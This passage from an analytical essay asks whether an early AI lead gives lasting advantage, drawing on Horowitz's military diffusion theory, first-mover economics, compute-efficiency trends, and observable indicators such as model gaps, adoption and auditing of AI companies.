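In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz studied why some militaries benefit from an invention and others don't. In his theory, the answer depends on how much money and organisational change the invention requires. The money needed depends on the cost of each weapon and whether civilian industry already makes something similar. Older organisations that define their purpose narrowly and rarely experiment find such change hardest.

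| What the invention demands | Who tends to benefit | Horowitz's example |
|---|---|---|
| Much money and much reorganisation | A few states, often for a long time | Aircraft carriers |
| Much money and less reorganisation | Rich states that choose to pay | Nuclear weapons |
| Little money and much reorganisation | New or flexible groups | Suicide bombing |

Britain built the first true aircraft carriers around the end of the First World War, but its navy went on treating aircraft largely as support for battleships. The American and Japanese navies gained more from the invention because they learned to use carriers as their main striking force, which required new tactics, training and career paths for officers. Horowitz's view is close to Ding's, but he also explains when an early lead lasts. If an invention is expensive and forces a military to reorganise, rivals may need decades to copy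 it even when they know exactly how it works.

Horowitz applied the theory to AI in a 2018 article, *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*. He compared AI to electricity or the combustion engine rather than to a single weapon. He expected AI to spread quickly, and early leads to be hard to keep, if militaries could adapt commercial systems. He expected leads to last longer where military uses required special systems with no civilian equivalent. Open-weight models have spread since then, which makes it more likely that militaries can adapt commercial AI for general tasks such as planning and software.

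Both the United States and China can pay for military AI, so by Horowitz's reasoning their willingness to reorganise should matter more than a gap of a few months between their models. Politics may also limit how far either reorganises. According to jacquesthibs, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. China's short record of the meeting adds little detail.

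A military lead can also be real without being decisive. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in 1949, but it did not stop the Soviet Union from tightening its control of Eastern Europe in those years. A lead in AI might be easier to use, because a cyberattack can be secret and is far less destructive than a nuclear strike. But GovAI warns that even the prospect of a decisive lead could provoke an international conflict, in which case getting ahead would make the leader less safe.

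Because of this uncertainty, some strategists avoid betting on one outcome. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, RAND advises the United States to preserve its freedom of action by learning to track frontier AI at home and abroad, modernising its security institutions and preparing crisis plans. Most of these steps would be useful whether or not a short lead matters.

### Profits, talent and standards against cheaper imitation

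The business scholars Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery described the commercial version of the argument in *First-Mover Advantages* (1988). A pioneer can learn faster than others, buy up scarce resources and win customers who find it inconvenient to switch. But followers can copy the pioneer's work for less than the pioneer spent, and they enter the market when it is clearer what customers want.

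A pioneer's best advantage in AI is access to scarce resources. OpenAI and Anthropic earn far more from AI than China's leading developers do, and they can spend that money on chips to build their next models. Talented researchers also tend to go where there are chips to work with. If AI takes over most of the research, though, human talent will matter less and compute will matter more. The leader would then keep a meaningful advantage only if it could still buy more chips than its rivals.

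Customers are less loyal, as their frequent switching on routing services shows, and common standards make switching easier. DeepSeek's paid service accepts requests in OpenAI's format, so a customer can move from one to the other with very little work. OpenAI set that standard but doesn't collect a fee from companies that copy it.

Epoch AI estimated that better methods halve the compute needed for a given performance every eight months. At that rate, a developer that keeps up with these methods and trains its model seven months after the leader needs only about 55% as much compute to match it. It can also save compute by skipping some experiments. Chinese companies also spend less time on safety testing. scaling01 thinks the true gap could be about a month longer than the measured one, because more thorough testing delays the release of American models. Chinese companies can save that time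 only as long as their government and customers accept less testing.

Even so, American companies have the commercial advantage for now, mainly because they earn so much more. That advantage could shrink fairly quickly if customers decided that a six-month-old model was good enough for most paid work, since prices would then fall towards the cost of running the cheaper models.

### What would show which view is right

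Each side is right under conditions that people can state in advance, though outsiders can check only some of them.

| Condition | What it would support | Can outsiders observe it? |
|---|---|---|
| American models keep speeding up and Chinese ones don't | A decisive research lead | Partly, from the gap in points between released models |
| Chinese developers still match new American abilities within about seven months | Diffusion | Yes, for released models |
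| Small firms adopt AI without specialists and use it for many hours a week | Fast adoption, with more value in a short lead | Yes in the United States, poorly in China |
| Most organisations install fixes before open models catch up | A useful lead in cyber security | Partly, from scans for outdated software |
| A military changes its units, training and tactics around AI | Lasting advantage for that military | Hardly, before a war |
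| Customers keep paying much more for the newest model | First-mover profits | Yes, from prices and company accounts |

Some of these conditions can hold at the same time. China could keep matching released American models on schedule while American companies pulled ahead with models they had not released. Even if Ding is right about the economy over 30 years, he could still be wrong about the balance of power if a research lead became decisive in the next three years.

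The information that would settle the dispute over research is the hardest to get. Forethought notes that the relevant data sit inside AI companies and argues for publishing them. GovAI wants governments to place auditors in the leading companies and require reports on how much research AI does, how fast models are improving and where the research money goes. METR's visit to Anthropic shows that outsiders can do such work, at least when a company agrees to it. A similar investigation at Moonshot or Z.ai would help show whether Chinese research is speeding up too.
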